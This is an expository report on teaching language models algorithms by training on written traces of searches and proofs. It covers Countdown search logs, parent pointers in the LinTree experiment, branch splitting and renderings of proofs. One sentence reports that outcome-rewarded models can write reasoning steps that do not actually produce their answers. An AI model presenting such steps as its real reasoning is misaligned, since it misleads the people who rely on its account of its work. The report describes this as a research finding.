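# Writing Search and Proof Traces as Text to Teach Language Models Algorithms

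## Algorithms, traces and next-token prediction

An algorithm is a precise step-by-step procedure that solves any problem of a given kind. Long addition is an algorithm, as is the usual way of finding a name in a sorted list. Computer programs carry out such procedures exactly, and many of them, including puzzle solvers, theorem provers and interpreters (programs that execute other programs line by line), can also print a record of every step. Since about 2021, researchers have written these records out as text and trained language models on them, hoping that a model that learns to produce the record will carry out the procedure as it writes. A program that supplies this training text is called a *solver*.

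Results range from near-perfect to almost nothing, sometimes within a single experiment. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) wrote solvers for several families of puzzles, had them print their steps in words, and used the text to train a small set of added weights for a 30-billion-parameter model. The model answered almost every unseen unit-conversion puzzle correctly. On the larger of two families of cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for hidden digits, it solved between 1% and 7%, although Patel's search program solved about 71%. Understanding what might explain this difference requires a precise account of what a step is and how a language model produces one.

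### Runs, traces and renderings

*The Generic Model of Computation* (Dershowitz, 2012) describes every ordinary step-by-step procedure as a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a transition function that takes each state to the next. The algorithm stops when the function gives no next state. A *state* has to contain everything, apart from the algorithm itself, that determines the next step, so the algorithm can use earlier history only if the current state stores it.

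Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, uses Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor as a small example. The state is a pair of whole numbers (a, b), with a at least as large as b. As long as b is above zero, the next state is (b, a mod b), where a mod b is the remainder after dividing a by b. Once b reaches zero, a is the answer. For the input 48 and 18 the states are:

(48, 18) → (18, 12) → (12, 6) → (6, 0)

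The answer is 6. The sequence of states an algorithm passes through on a particular input is called a *run*. Anyone who has the transition function can check a run step by step without knowing the answer in advance.

A *rendering* is a rule for what to write about each state of a run, in what order and in what words. The resulting text is a *trace*. One rendering of the run above gives "a=48 b=18; a=18 b=12; a=12 b=6; a=6 b=0; answer 6". Another rendering of the same run gives "48 divided by 18 leaves 12. 18 divided by 12 leaves 6. 12 divided by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6." The first trace names the variables and repeats the whole state each time. In the second, the reader has to notice that each sentence after the first divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder. A trace is valid if each written step is a legal step of the algorithm on the given input.

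### Search trees

Euclid's method requires no guessing, but many puzzles allow several moves at each point and give no rule for choosing the right one, so a program has to try moves and give up those that fail. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained language models on one such puzzle, Countdown, in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the numbers might be 2, 3 and 5 and the target 16, with only addition and multiplication allowed. A move replaces two numbers with their sum or product, so there are six possible first moves, and each leaves two numbers for one last move.

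| First move | Numbers left | Their sum | Their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5, 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 × 3 | 5, 6 | 11 | 30 |
| 2 + 5 | 3, 7 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 × 5 | 3, 10 | 13 | 30 |
| 3 + 5 | 2, 8 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 × 5 | 2, 15 | 17 | 30 |

This can be drawn as a *search tree*, with the starting numbers at the top and a line for each move. Only one of the tree's twelve endpoints is the target.

*Depth-first search* follows one branch to its end before it tries another. It goes through the table row by row, visiting 2 + 3, then 10, then 25, before returning to the start (*backtracking*) and trying 2 × 3. It reaches 16 at the fifteenth position after the start. *Breadth-first search* visits all six first moves before any endpoint and reaches 16 at the sixteenth position. With four numbers and all four arithmetic operations, the version Gandhi and colleagues used, there are 24 options for the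 first move alone, so the search order starts to matter a great deal.

*Heuristic search* orders the options by a rough estimate of how close each one is to the goal. Gandhi and colleagues used two estimates: the gap between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers, and the distance from the remaining numbers to the target's factors. In the small example, the sum estimate is misleading. It ranks 3 × 5 as the best first move, because 2 and 15 add up to 17, but neither of that move's endpoints is 16. The factor estimate ranks 3 + 5 first, because 2 and 8 both divide 16, and the answer is then one move away.

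The numbers 5 and 5 describe a position in the puzzle. The state of a depth-first search includes both this position and a list of the branches not yet tried, which the program needs to backtrack after a failure.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof is a list of statements in which every line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed set. The rules look only at the form of the statements, so a program can check each line. One familiar rule, modus ponens, licenses the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". With that rule alone:

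1. It is raining. (premise)
2. If it is raining, the street is wet. (premise)
3. If the street is wet, the street is slippery. (premise)
4. The street is wet. (from 1 and 2, by modus ponens)
5. The street is slippery. (from 4 and 3, by modus ponens)

Finding a proof requires a search. Suppose the premises also included "if it is raining, the sky is grey". A theorem prover might first derive that the sky is grey, a valid but useless step. The step is part of the prover's run, whose state is the set of statements derived so far, but a tidy proof leaves it out.

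Checking a trace line by line also tests whether its steps are correct, separately from its conclusion. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which deals with language models and logic problems, starts from this distinction, since a model can reach the right answer after an invalid step or the wrong answer after some valid ones.

### Six texts about one puzzle

The Countdown puzzle above can give rise to several texts that look alike and do different jobs.

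| Text | Example for 2, 3, 5 and the target 16 |
|---|---|
| Final answer | (3 + 5) × 2 |
| Solution path | 3 + 5 = 8, leaving 2 and 8. 2 × 8 = 16. |
| Search log | 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5. 5 + 5 = 10, no. 5 × 5 = 25, no. Back to the start. 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6 … and so on, down to 16. |
| Proof | 3, 5 and 2 are given. 8 is reachable, by adding 3 and 5. 16 is reachable, by multiplying 8 and 2. |
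| After-the-fact explanation | The answer is (3 + 5) × 2, because 16 is twice 8 and 3 and 5 make 8. |
| Description of the algorithm | Combine two numbers. If the result cannot lead to the target, go back and try the next combination. |

The *search log* is the trace of a search, including its failures. Deleting the failures leaves the *solution path*, which is shorter and easier to read. But it doesn't show why to begin with 3 + 5, because the reason is that the other five first moves fail. In this puzzle the solution path is nearly a proof that 16 is reachable. The target 18 appears nowhere in the tree, so it has no solution path. A log of the complete tree would prove this, as would a cleverer general argument.

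An explanation written after the fact may be true, but its author already had the answer, so the explanation may have played no part in finding it.

Descriptions also differ from runs in how many inputs they cover. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 written instructions for binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the number. The instructions work for any sorted list. GPT-4 then wrote eleven numbered lines for one list of nine numbers and the target 18. The middle element is 13, which is less than 18, so the search moves to the upper half and continues until it finds 18 in the last position. These eleven lines are a trace, which applies only to that input and which a reader could check against the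 instructions.

### Tokens, transformers and attention

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In an example from Phuong and Hutter (2022), *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." has 36 tokens if split into characters and 7 if split into words. Practical systems use something in between, with common words and word fragments as tokens. The vocabulary of Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has about 128,000 entries, according to Serret (2026), *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*.

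Most current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, called the *prefix*, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Each such computation is called a *forward pass*. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

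Inside the network, information moves between positions through *attention*. Serret compares it to a database lookup. The position that needs information computes a vector called a query, and the positions it can draw on each have two further vectors, a key and a value. The network compares the query q with each key k_t and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q · k_u / √d)

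Here d is the length of the key vectors. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Unlike a real database, which returns the one entry whose key matches exactly, attention returns a blend, though the blend is close to a single entry when one key fits far better than the rest. A mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so each position uses only itself and earlier positions.

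Suppose the text so far in the Euclid trace is "a=48 b=18; a=18 b=12; a=". The next token should be 12, which the model can copy from after the latest "b=" with a single lookup. After the following "b=", the model has to retrieve both 18 and 12 and compute 18 mod 12. Attention makes this method possible, though a particular trained network may use a different one.

### Why write the steps out

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) gave the basic argument for traces. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent operations it can do in sequence in one forward pass, however hard the problem is. A model that has to give the greatest common divisor straight after reading two numbers must fit all the divisions into very few passes, and larger numbers can need more divisions.

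Writing out the steps gives a longer calculation more computation, because the model runs another forward pass for each token it writes. The tokens also stay in the prefix, where attention can retrieve them, so the model doesn't have to hold all intermediate results in its internal activations. In the Euclid trace, each line requires only one remainder. Later papers, including *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), prove results about how much the written steps add.

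Nye and colleagues mention further benefits of writing out intermediate steps. Each token is one of a finite set of symbols, so small numerical inaccuracies inside the network do not carry over from step to step as they would if the network passed its raw activations along. People can also read the steps, find common mistakes and change the format to address them. However, a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length, so in theory it cannot exactly simulate algorithms that need more computation than that. Nye and colleagues doubt that this limit matters much in practice, since a large model may in effect memorise the answers to a relevant range of inputs.

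The text a model writes while working toward its answer is now called a *chain of thought*. A trace, as used here, is a chain of thought in which an algorithm determines the correct next step.

### Training on correct text, running on its own

*Supervised fine-tuning* takes a model that has already learned to predict general text and trains it further on chosen examples, here problems together with their traces. If p is the problem and r_1, r_2, … are the tokens of the trace, the training adjusts the network's weights to increase the sum

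log P(r_1 | p) + log P(r_2 | p, r_1) + log P(r_3 | p, r_1, r_2) + …

In every term, the prefix comes from the solver's correct text, even where the model would have written something else. This is called *teacher forcing*, which *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) traces back to Williams and Zipser (1989). When the trained model is used, there is no correct text to supply, so it continues from its own earlier output. Lamb and colleagues call this the *free-running* mode.

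The Euclid trace illustrates the difference. Suppose a free-running model mistakenly writes (18, 11) instead of (18, 12). If it makes no other mistake, it continues with (11, 7), (7, 4), (4, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 0), and answers 1, which is wrong even though every later step is valid. The model never had to continue from such errors during training, because the solver does not make them.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) estimate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a model that errs on each token with probability ε reproduces a text of L tokens with probability about (1 − ε)^L. With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error is over 86%. A surrounding program that checks lines and backtracks could correct many of these errors.

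Bachmann and Nagarajan are more concerned that teacher forcing may fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor in the first place. They test this on graphs in which several separate paths lead out from a start node and only one ends at the goal. The model is trained to output the nodes on that path. Once the correct prefix includes the first node after the start, the model can find each following node by copying from the list of edges, so nearly all the tokens are easy. The hard part is choosing that first node, which the model learns badly. Transformers failed this task even on new graphs of the same kind as those in training. The task is small and artificial, and its solutions contain no written search, but it shows that a model can have a high average score on next tokens and still fail on the one that determines whether the answer is right.

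*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several complete answers to a problem, a program checks the final result of each, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so training reinforces any steps that lead to a correct answer. The checker can be simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one for its evaluations that takes the answer from a marked field, rounds numbers where necessary and compares the result with the reference.

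A solver can be used for both kinds of training. In *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026), a program executes questions about the spatial layout of images, and its intermediate results become the traces for a first stage of supervised fine-tuning. The second stage rewards the model for matching the program's final answers and for keeping to the output format, and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question.

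This kind of reinforcement learning lets the model practise continuing from its own output, but the reward does not depend on the steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that on some tasks, cutting the trained model's reasoning short hardly changed its answer, so the written steps amounted to an after-the-fact explanation.

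### The first experiments

Nye and colleagues called their written steps a *scratchpad*. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad follows the grade-school method. After the first column it records the remaining digits 2 and 5, the result digit 6 and the carry 1. They trained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten digits as well. On the longer sums, models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size, while models without one failed completely. For Python programs, they defined a trace more narrowly than this report does, as the executed lines of code in order, each followed by the values of the variables. On small synthetic programs, traces raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned model of about 137 billion parameters from 20% to 41.5%. When the training data was only 374 programming tasks written by people, the model with traces got 5%, compared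 with 10% for the model that predicted outputs directly. With more training data, the model with traces was the more accurate of the two.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out reasoning steps without any further training. They put a few worked examples in ordinary language, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, before the question. The largest models of the time then wrote out their own steps and solved far more school mathematics problems, whereas smaller models produced fluent but illogical steps. When the examples replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, or placed it after the answer, the models did about as well as with no steps at all. The gain therefore depended on what the steps contained and on their coming before the answer, and extra forward passes alone did not help these models.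 Because the models were only prompted, these tests leave open what training on dots might achieve.

The term "scratchpad" still means something slightly different from "chain of thought". The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, while in a chain of thought the intermediate values merely appear one after another. According to the survey, neither keeps alternative candidates available, which a search must do.

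*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) brought search into this line of work. Its expert was a program that solved mazes by breadth-first search. Imitation learning usually trains a network to predict only the expert's action in each situation. Yang and colleagues also recorded the intermediate stages of the search, as a series of grids that marked which cells it had reached and, after it met the goal, the path back to the start. They trained a network to predict the whole series and then the move. On mazes with new layouts, this network succeeded every time, while one trained only on the moves never did. The grids are a run in the strict sense, even though they are not sentences, because each grid contained what was needed to compute the next, and the network predicted it from the previous grid alone.

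## Writing a search tree as a line of text

A language model writes one token after another, so the trace of a branching search needs a *linearisation*, a rule that puts the steps of the tree into a single order. Gandhi and colleagues generated their Countdown logs with twelve solvers, all variants of depth-first or breadth-first search, and needed one format to fit them all. They therefore defined a vocabulary for the parts of a search and decided for each part whether to write it out.

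### The Stream of Search vocabulary

| Part of the search | Meaning | In the Countdown logs |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The position the solver is exploring | Written |
| Goal state | The target | Written beside each position |
| State queue | Positions found but not yet explored | No separate list |
| State expansion | Finding the positions one move away | One line for each move tried |
| Exploration choice | Which position to explore next | Written, as a move to a numbered position |
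| Pruning | Discarding positions unlikely to lead to the goal | Left out |
| Backtracking | Going back to an earlier position | Written, as a move to a numbered position |
| Goal check | Comparing a result with the target | Written |
| Heuristic | Estimated distance from the goal | Left out |

Gandhi and colleagues expected a written operation to become an explicit move in the model's reasoning. They argued that the model is more likely to represent an unwritten operation internally, and that later training can improve this representation. They therefore wrote out positions, jumps and goal checks, and left out the estimates their solvers used to rank and discard positions. The estimates were crude, so it made some sense not to teach a model to reproduce them. Their argument for leaving out the estimates is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on logs that include them, which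 they mention as a possible extension.

The logs need no line for the queue because a reader can work it out. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, use a related format in which each step contains the visited state, an estimate of its value and its children. The states still waiting after step t are

F_t = (N(s_0) ∪ N(s_1) ∪ … ∪ N(s_t)) \ {s_0, s_1, …, s_t}

where s_0 to s_t are the visited states and N(s) is the set of children of s. In words, this is every child listed so far, minus every state already visited. A program computes this easily, but a model has to do it by attention over a text that keeps growing. Writing the queue out may be worth the space, since small transformers reliably learned breadth-first traversal from traces that contained it, as Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*

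### One puzzle in three renderings

In one puzzle from Gandhi and colleagues, the player has to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. There are 24 possible first moves, 12 second moves after each of those, and then 4 last moves. That would make 1,152 endpoints, but the actual tree is smaller because the rules allow only non-negative whole numbers. One solution is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18.

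Suppose a depth-first solver begins with 74 + 24 but then tries 44 − 36 before 36 + 44. The table shows three ways to write this search as text, where s0 stands for the four starting numbers.

| Move | Solution path | Search log | Log with parent pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 + 24 = 98, leaving 36, 44, 98 | 74 + 24 = 98, leaving 36, 44, 98 | from s0: 74 + 24 = 98, giving s1 (36, 44, 98) |
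| 2 | | 44 − 36 = 8, leaving 98, 8 | from s1: 44 − 36 = 8, giving s2 (98, 8) |
| 3 | | 98 − 8 = 90, no | from s2: 98 − 8 = 90, giving s3, no |
| 4 | | 98 + 8 = 106, no | from s2: 98 + 8 = 106, giving s4, no |
| 5 | | 98 × 8 = 784, no | from s2: 98 × 8 = 784, giving s5, no |
| 6 | 36 + 44 = 80, leaving 98, 80 | 36 + 44 = 80, leaving 98, 80 | from s1: 36 + 44 = 80, giving s6 (98, 80) |
| 7 | 98 − 80 = 18, goal | 98 − 80 = 18, goal | from s6: 98 − 80 = 18, giving s7, goal |

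Each log has seven steps. Three form the solution path, and the other four belong to the failed branch that begins with 44 − 36. The label after "from" is a *parent pointer*, which identifies the earlier state that a step continues. Parent pointers add no steps, and they let a reader recover the solution without doing any arithmetic, by following the labels from s7 back to s6, s1 and s0.

Real logs are longer. For this puzzle, Gandhi and colleagues print a log from a breadth-first solver that keeps up to five children of each position. The log contains 31 attempted moves in about 75 lines, while the solution path takes nine lines in a similar format. The solver also finds a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

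Every position in that log has a numeric address. The start is node 0. Children are numbered from zero, so the start's fifth child is node 0,4 and that node's third child is 0,4,2. When the solver jumps, one line gives the destination's address and the next repeats the position there. Removing the last number of an address gives the parent's address, so the addresses already serve as parent pointers. Models seem to handle them well. The trained model jumped to a node without a parent only about eight times in a thousand logs, although it made about two arithmetic errors per log.

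The same log leaves out the heuristic, so it doesn't show why the solver visits the start's children in the order 0,0, then 0,4, 0,1, 0,2 and 0,3. The original paper describes the sum estimate as the distance between the sum of the remaining numbers and the target. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024), which reused the code behind these logs, instead describes it as the total of each remaining number's distance from the target. Under this second description, the five positions score 36, 52, 72, 76 and 76, which matches the order of the visits. A model trained on such logs gets only the order, so it has to learn something like the estimate from many examples.

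Moon and colleagues also found errors in the code. If a puzzle contained the same number twice, the code for solution paths deleted both copies after a move that used only one. For the numbers 28, 23, 28 and 14 and the target 18, the resulting text shows 28 multiplied by 23, drops the other 28 and later marks 46 as equal to 18. They corrected this and removed redundant visits to endpoints, which appeared in the breadth-first logs but not in the depth-first ones. Because a program can write out a correct solver's run incorrectly, it makes sense to check the training text itself for trace validity.

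### What the flat order leaves out

Writing a tree on one line doesn't have to lose anything. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, restate a classical result: a depth-first log that marks every move to a new child and every return to a parent determines the shape of the tree exactly. With U for a move to a new child and D for a return, the seven-move search above, followed back to the start at the end, is

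UUUDUDUDDUUDDD

A tree with n nodes takes 2(n − 1) letters, so this one, with eight nodes, takes 14.

The loss comes from leaving out the returns. Without the Ds, the string is just seven Us, which is the same for all 429 shapes of tree with eight nodes. The contents of the lines narrow down the possibilities. In the search log without pointers, move 6 leaves 98 and 80, and 98 exists only after 74 + 24, so the solver must have gone back to the position with 36, 44 and 98. If it had gone back to the start, adding 36 and 44 would have left 74, 24 and 80. A reader can usually work out where the solver returned to, but only by checking earlier lines for a position that fits.

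Sometimes even the remaining numbers aren't enough to identify a node. In the published log, 36 and 54 remain at two different nodes. The solver reaches one through 74 − 44 = 30 and 24 + 30 = 54, and the other through 44 − 24 = 20 and 74 − 20 = 54. It could finish from either, since 54 − 36 = 18. If a log returned to "36, 54" with no address or history, a reader couldn't tell which operations belong in the answer.

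How often this matters depends on the search order. When a depth-first solver backtracks, it always returns to an ancestor of the position it just left. Best-first search, which always expands the most promising position found so far, can jump between distant branches at every step.

### The LinTree experiment

Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, measured the effect of parent pointers on what a model learns. They note that the reasoning text of current language models has the same gap: a model may write that it will try a different approach without identifying the point it is going back to. Their experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, on three kinds of puzzle:

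- In Blocks World, the model has to rearrange four to ten stacked blocks into a given arrangement by moving one uncovered block at a time.
- In Navigation, it has to find a route between two cells of a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles.
- In Sokoban, it has to push two boxes onto two goal squares in a small maze.

For each domain, a best-first solver with a hand-written heuristic produced the search logs for 20,000 training puzzles. Kang and colleagues wrote out each search in two formats. In the first, a line contains an action and the resulting state. The second adds pointers, which are the number of the state the action starts from and a number for the new state. The searches, base model and training settings were the same for both formats, so any consistent difference should come from the pointers.

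The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the logs, each of which ends with the final plan, and then through reinforcement learning on a separate set of 20,000 puzzles. An attempt earned nothing unless its plan was correct and its written search was valid, which is stricter than a purely outcome-based reward. A correct attempt earned

R = 1 − 0.005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …)

with one term in the brackets for each expansion, that is, each step of the search. The deduction can never reach 0.5, so a long correct search still earns more than a wrong one.

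The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, with the average number of expansions in brackets. The last two rows are for a conventional search program that uses the same language model only to score moves.

| Method | Blocks World | Navigation | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no pointers | 90.0 (9.1) | 90.6 (15.4) | 74.8 (68.2) |
| Fine-tuning, pointers | 89.6 (9.1) | 95.2 (15.6) | 85.6 (73.3) |
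| Then reinforcement learning, no pointers | 97.3 (8.3) | 94.9 (14.8) | 85.9 (63.5) |
| Then reinforcement learning, pointers | 100.0 (7.3) | 100.0 (14.3) | 89.6 (52.8) |
| The same, with illegal moves ruled out | – | – | 98.9 (54.7) |
| External search, before reinforcement learning | 99.7 (9.5) | 100.0 (20.3) | 94.9 (73.2) |
| External search, after reinforcement learning | 99.8 (8.6) | 100.0 (17.0) | 99.1 (64.1) |

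After fine-tuning, pointers made a large difference in Sokoban, a smaller one in Navigation and none in Blocks World, where the 0.4-point gap is well within the standard error of about one point. Kang and colleagues don't explain this, but Blocks World searches may have had too few jumps for the pointers to matter, since they took about nine expansions compared with about seventy in Sokoban.

Reinforcement learning improved every model and narrowed the Sokoban gap from 10.8 points to 3.7. The model with pointers solved every test puzzle in the other two domains. It also needed fewer expansions in all three domains, which was not true after fine-tuning. The standard errors measure variation between test puzzles, not between training runs, so I put more weight on the consistent direction of the results after reinforcement learning than on the exact size of the Sokoban gap.

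### Where the gain came from

A model can reach the goal in its search and still write down the wrong plan, which Kang and colleagues call an extraction failure. In Sokoban, extraction failures made up 81% of the fine-tuned models' failures without pointers and 54% with them. The share was also lower with pointers in the other two domains, though only slightly in Navigation (95%, compared with 97% without).

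Combining these shares with the success rates gives rough failure rates across all puzzles. Without pointers, the fine-tuned Sokoban model found the goal but wrote a wrong plan in about 20% of puzzles, and its search failed in about 5%. With pointers, the figures were about 8% and 7%. The whole gain at this stage therefore seems to come from reading the plan off the log more accurately, because the searches succeeded no more often. After reinforcement learning, the figures were about 10% and 4% without pointers, and about 5% and 6% with them.

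These estimates may overstate how often extraction failed without pointers. A log without pointers doesn't contain the tree, so Kang and colleagues counted a search as successful if any path through the visited states led from the start to the goal. This may count some faulty searches as successful.

There is some evidence that pointers also improve the search, including the lower number of expansions after reinforcement learning. In Navigation, the cells the model visited were also slightly further apart on average with pointers (4.19 steps) than without (4.11), and closest together with external search (3.99). These differences are small, but they fit Kang and colleagues' suggestion that a model with a clear record of where it has been is better at looking elsewhere.

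### Comparison with an external search program

Kang and colleagues first asked whether a model that sees the whole log searches better than one that sees only the current position. To test this, they trained the same language model to score a single move, given the current state and the goal, and had a best-first search program choose the move with the best score. The program stored the tree and computed the result of each move, so it never made an illegal move.

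Without pointers, the model that wrote its own log solved fewer puzzles than the external search in every domain, despite having more information. With pointers and reinforcement learning, it matched the external search in Blocks World and Navigation with fewer expansions, but was still almost ten points behind in Sokoban.

In Sokoban, one move can change the position of both the player and a box, and an error carries over into later steps. Kang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which a program prevented the model from writing illegal moves, such as walking into a wall. Success rose from 89.6% for the model on its own to 98.9%, almost the same as for external search, with about 55 expansions instead of 64. This constraint requires parent pointers because the program needs the state a move starts from to check whether the move is legal. The comparison with external search is fair,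 since that method also has the rules built in.

The experiment covers one small model and three puzzles in which the model can see all the relevant information. Kang and colleagues say that open-ended reasoning would need additional designs, and they leave open how the benefit changes with larger models.

### Recording blocked moves

The Navigation logs also had to include attempts to walk into a wall. When Kang and colleagues left these out, the model failed to learn a valid search during fine-tuning, with or without pointers, though they give no figures for this.

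An example from Kang and colleagues shows what the blocked moves add. The solver starts at row 7, column 6, or (7, 6), and the goal is at (5, 2). It goes up twice to (5, 6), which is four steps from the goal if walls are ignored. Moving left to (5, 5) would bring it within three steps, but that cell is a wall. So the solver goes back to (6, 6) and moves left to (6, 5), which is four steps from the goal. If the log omits the blocked move, the solver appears to ignore the most promising option. They suggest that this is the problem, because the model learns from the heuristic to expect the best-scoring move next, and the log then shows a different one.

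I'm not sure this is the whole explanation. The same log contains a blocked move to the right from (5, 4), which the heuristic would not have ranked first because it leads away from the goal. The solver seems to record every wall next to a state it expands. The blocked lines might therefore also help by copying the relevant part of the map into the log where the model needs it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

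Omitting discarded moves isn't always harmful. The Countdown solvers also pruned moves without recording them, and a model still learned to search from their logs. But that model trained on 500,000 logs, 25 times as many as in Navigation, and the puzzles were very different.

### Length

Each failed branch makes the log longer, and a transformer can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its *context length*. Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown model had a context length of 4,096 tokens. They used four-number puzzles because a log for five numbers can be 60,000 tokens long. By the same count as before, a five-number puzzle has 46,080 endpoints, forty times as many as a four-number puzzle.

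Moon and colleagues treated each line of a log as a single action during reinforcement learning, which cut the number of steps to less than 5% of the number of tokens. A line must therefore average more than twenty tokens, so a context of 4,096 tokens holds at most about 200 lines. Because of this limit, the solvers relied on heuristics and pruning, even though these miss some solutions. Only about 57% of the training logs reached the target. A longer context would help, but the computation it requires grows with the square of its length.

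The limit also affects which puzzles enter the training data. Kang and colleagues removed two of the four boxes from each Sokoban level because searches on the original levels can take more than 5,000 expansions. They then discarded every puzzle with a training log of more than 16,000 tokens. We therefore learn little from their results about how well parent pointers work in very long searches, where keeping track of the tree is hardest.

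### Giving each branch its own text

One way around the limit is to split the tree across several texts. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, trained a model to list the possible next moves from a position side by side and mark each one as viable, a dead end or the goal. A program then gives each viable move a separate context containing the path to that move, and the model continues from there. The model doesn't see unrelated branches, so it never has to work out which earlier state a line continues.

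Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved all 100 test puzzles after fine-tuning with separate branches on 1,200 puzzles from the Game of 24, which is Countdown with the target fixed at 24. The same base model solved 47% after training on complete search logs in a single text and 17% after training on solution paths. On 100 further puzzles that had no solution, the model trained with separate branches correctly gave up on 97, while the model trained on complete logs gave up on none of them.

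The gap doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because these methods differ in other ways too. A program does part of the search by choosing which branch the model continues. The flat logs were also hard to use. In the printed example, groups of second moves follow one another with no label for their starting position, and the log has 48 first moves because it lists both 4 + 5 and 5 + 4. A flat log with parent pointers would have been a closer comparison.

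*TreeFlex* (2026) uses a similar method for agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks in many steps. The agent chooses an earlier node by its label and gives an instruction for what to do next. In programming tasks, the program running the agent restores the code as it was at that node, along with either the text the model had at that point or a shortened version of it. The label works like a parent pointer, except that the model doesn't have to find the earlier state in its own log.

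## Writing a formal proof as text

Each line of a search log continues from one earlier state, so one parent pointer per line is enough to recover the tree. A line of a proof often needs more than one pointer, because a rule such as modus ponens combines two earlier statements. Several later lines may also use the same statement. A proof is therefore a graph of dependencies, with an arrow into each statement from every statement that justifies it. The arrows never form a loop, because a statement in a loop would be part of its own proof.

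Writing this graph as text requires choosing an order for the statements, a way for each line to refer to the earlier lines it uses, and a step size (how much reasoning goes into each line).

### Possible orders

A proof's statements can be written in any order that puts each one after the statements that justify it, and most proofs allow several such orders. *Pelican Soup Framework* (2024), which generates artificial logical text to study what language models learn from it, picks one of these orders at random. It also lists all the premises in the first line of each proof, because models trained without that list brought irrelevant variables into their proofs.

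*Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) uses the same freedom to split proofs into single training steps. The text before a step must contain everything the step depends on and nothing that depends on the step. It may also include unrelated parts of the proof.

A proof can also run from the goal back to the premises. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) defines a restricted mathematical English in which a forward step begins "We have" and a backward step begins "It suffices to prove". Each backward step replaces the current goal with a new one, until only known facts remain.

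### One proof in three renderings

Suppose the premises are P, "P implies Q" and "Q implies R", and the goal is R. Written forward, the proof takes two steps after the premises:

1. P (premise)
2. P implies Q (premise)
3. Q implies R (premise)
4. Q (from 1 and 2)
5. R (from 4 and 3)

Many automated provers use a different method, *resolution*. They assume that the goal is false and look for a contradiction. They write each statement as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, so "P implies Q" becomes "not P, or Q". The resolution rule takes two lists, one containing a statement and the other its negation, deletes that pair and joins what is left. The same proof now takes three steps:

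1. P (premise)
2. not P, or Q (premise)
3. not Q, or R (premise)
4. not R (the goal, negated)
5. not Q (from 3 and 4)
6. not P (from 2 and 5)
7. contradiction (from 1 and 6)

In sentences, the proof might read: "P holds and P implies Q, so Q holds. Since Q implies R, R holds as well."

| Rendering | What a next-token predictor has to look up |
|---|---|
| Forward steps | An implication whose left side is already in the text, so that it can copy the right side |
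| Refutation | A line containing the opposite of the newest result, so that it can copy whatever remains after deleting the pair |
| Sentences | The same as for forward steps, but without line numbers, and with Q missing from the reasons in the second sentence |

In the refutation, the model has to keep track of negations, and the last line doesn't mention R. The model has to learn that a contradiction proves the goal, which appears only in negated form on line 4. The version written in sentences is the shortest, but a reader has to notice that its second sentence relies on the end of the first.

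Irrelevant premises affect the forward proof and the refutation differently. If the premises also include "P implies S", a forward proof can waste a step deriving S, while the refutation above never uses that premise. If they include "S implies R" instead, the forward proof never uses it, but the refutation can derive "not S" from the negated goal, and nothing further follows from that. To predict the right next line, a model has to avoid these useless steps as well as invalid ones.

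### How the order affects learning

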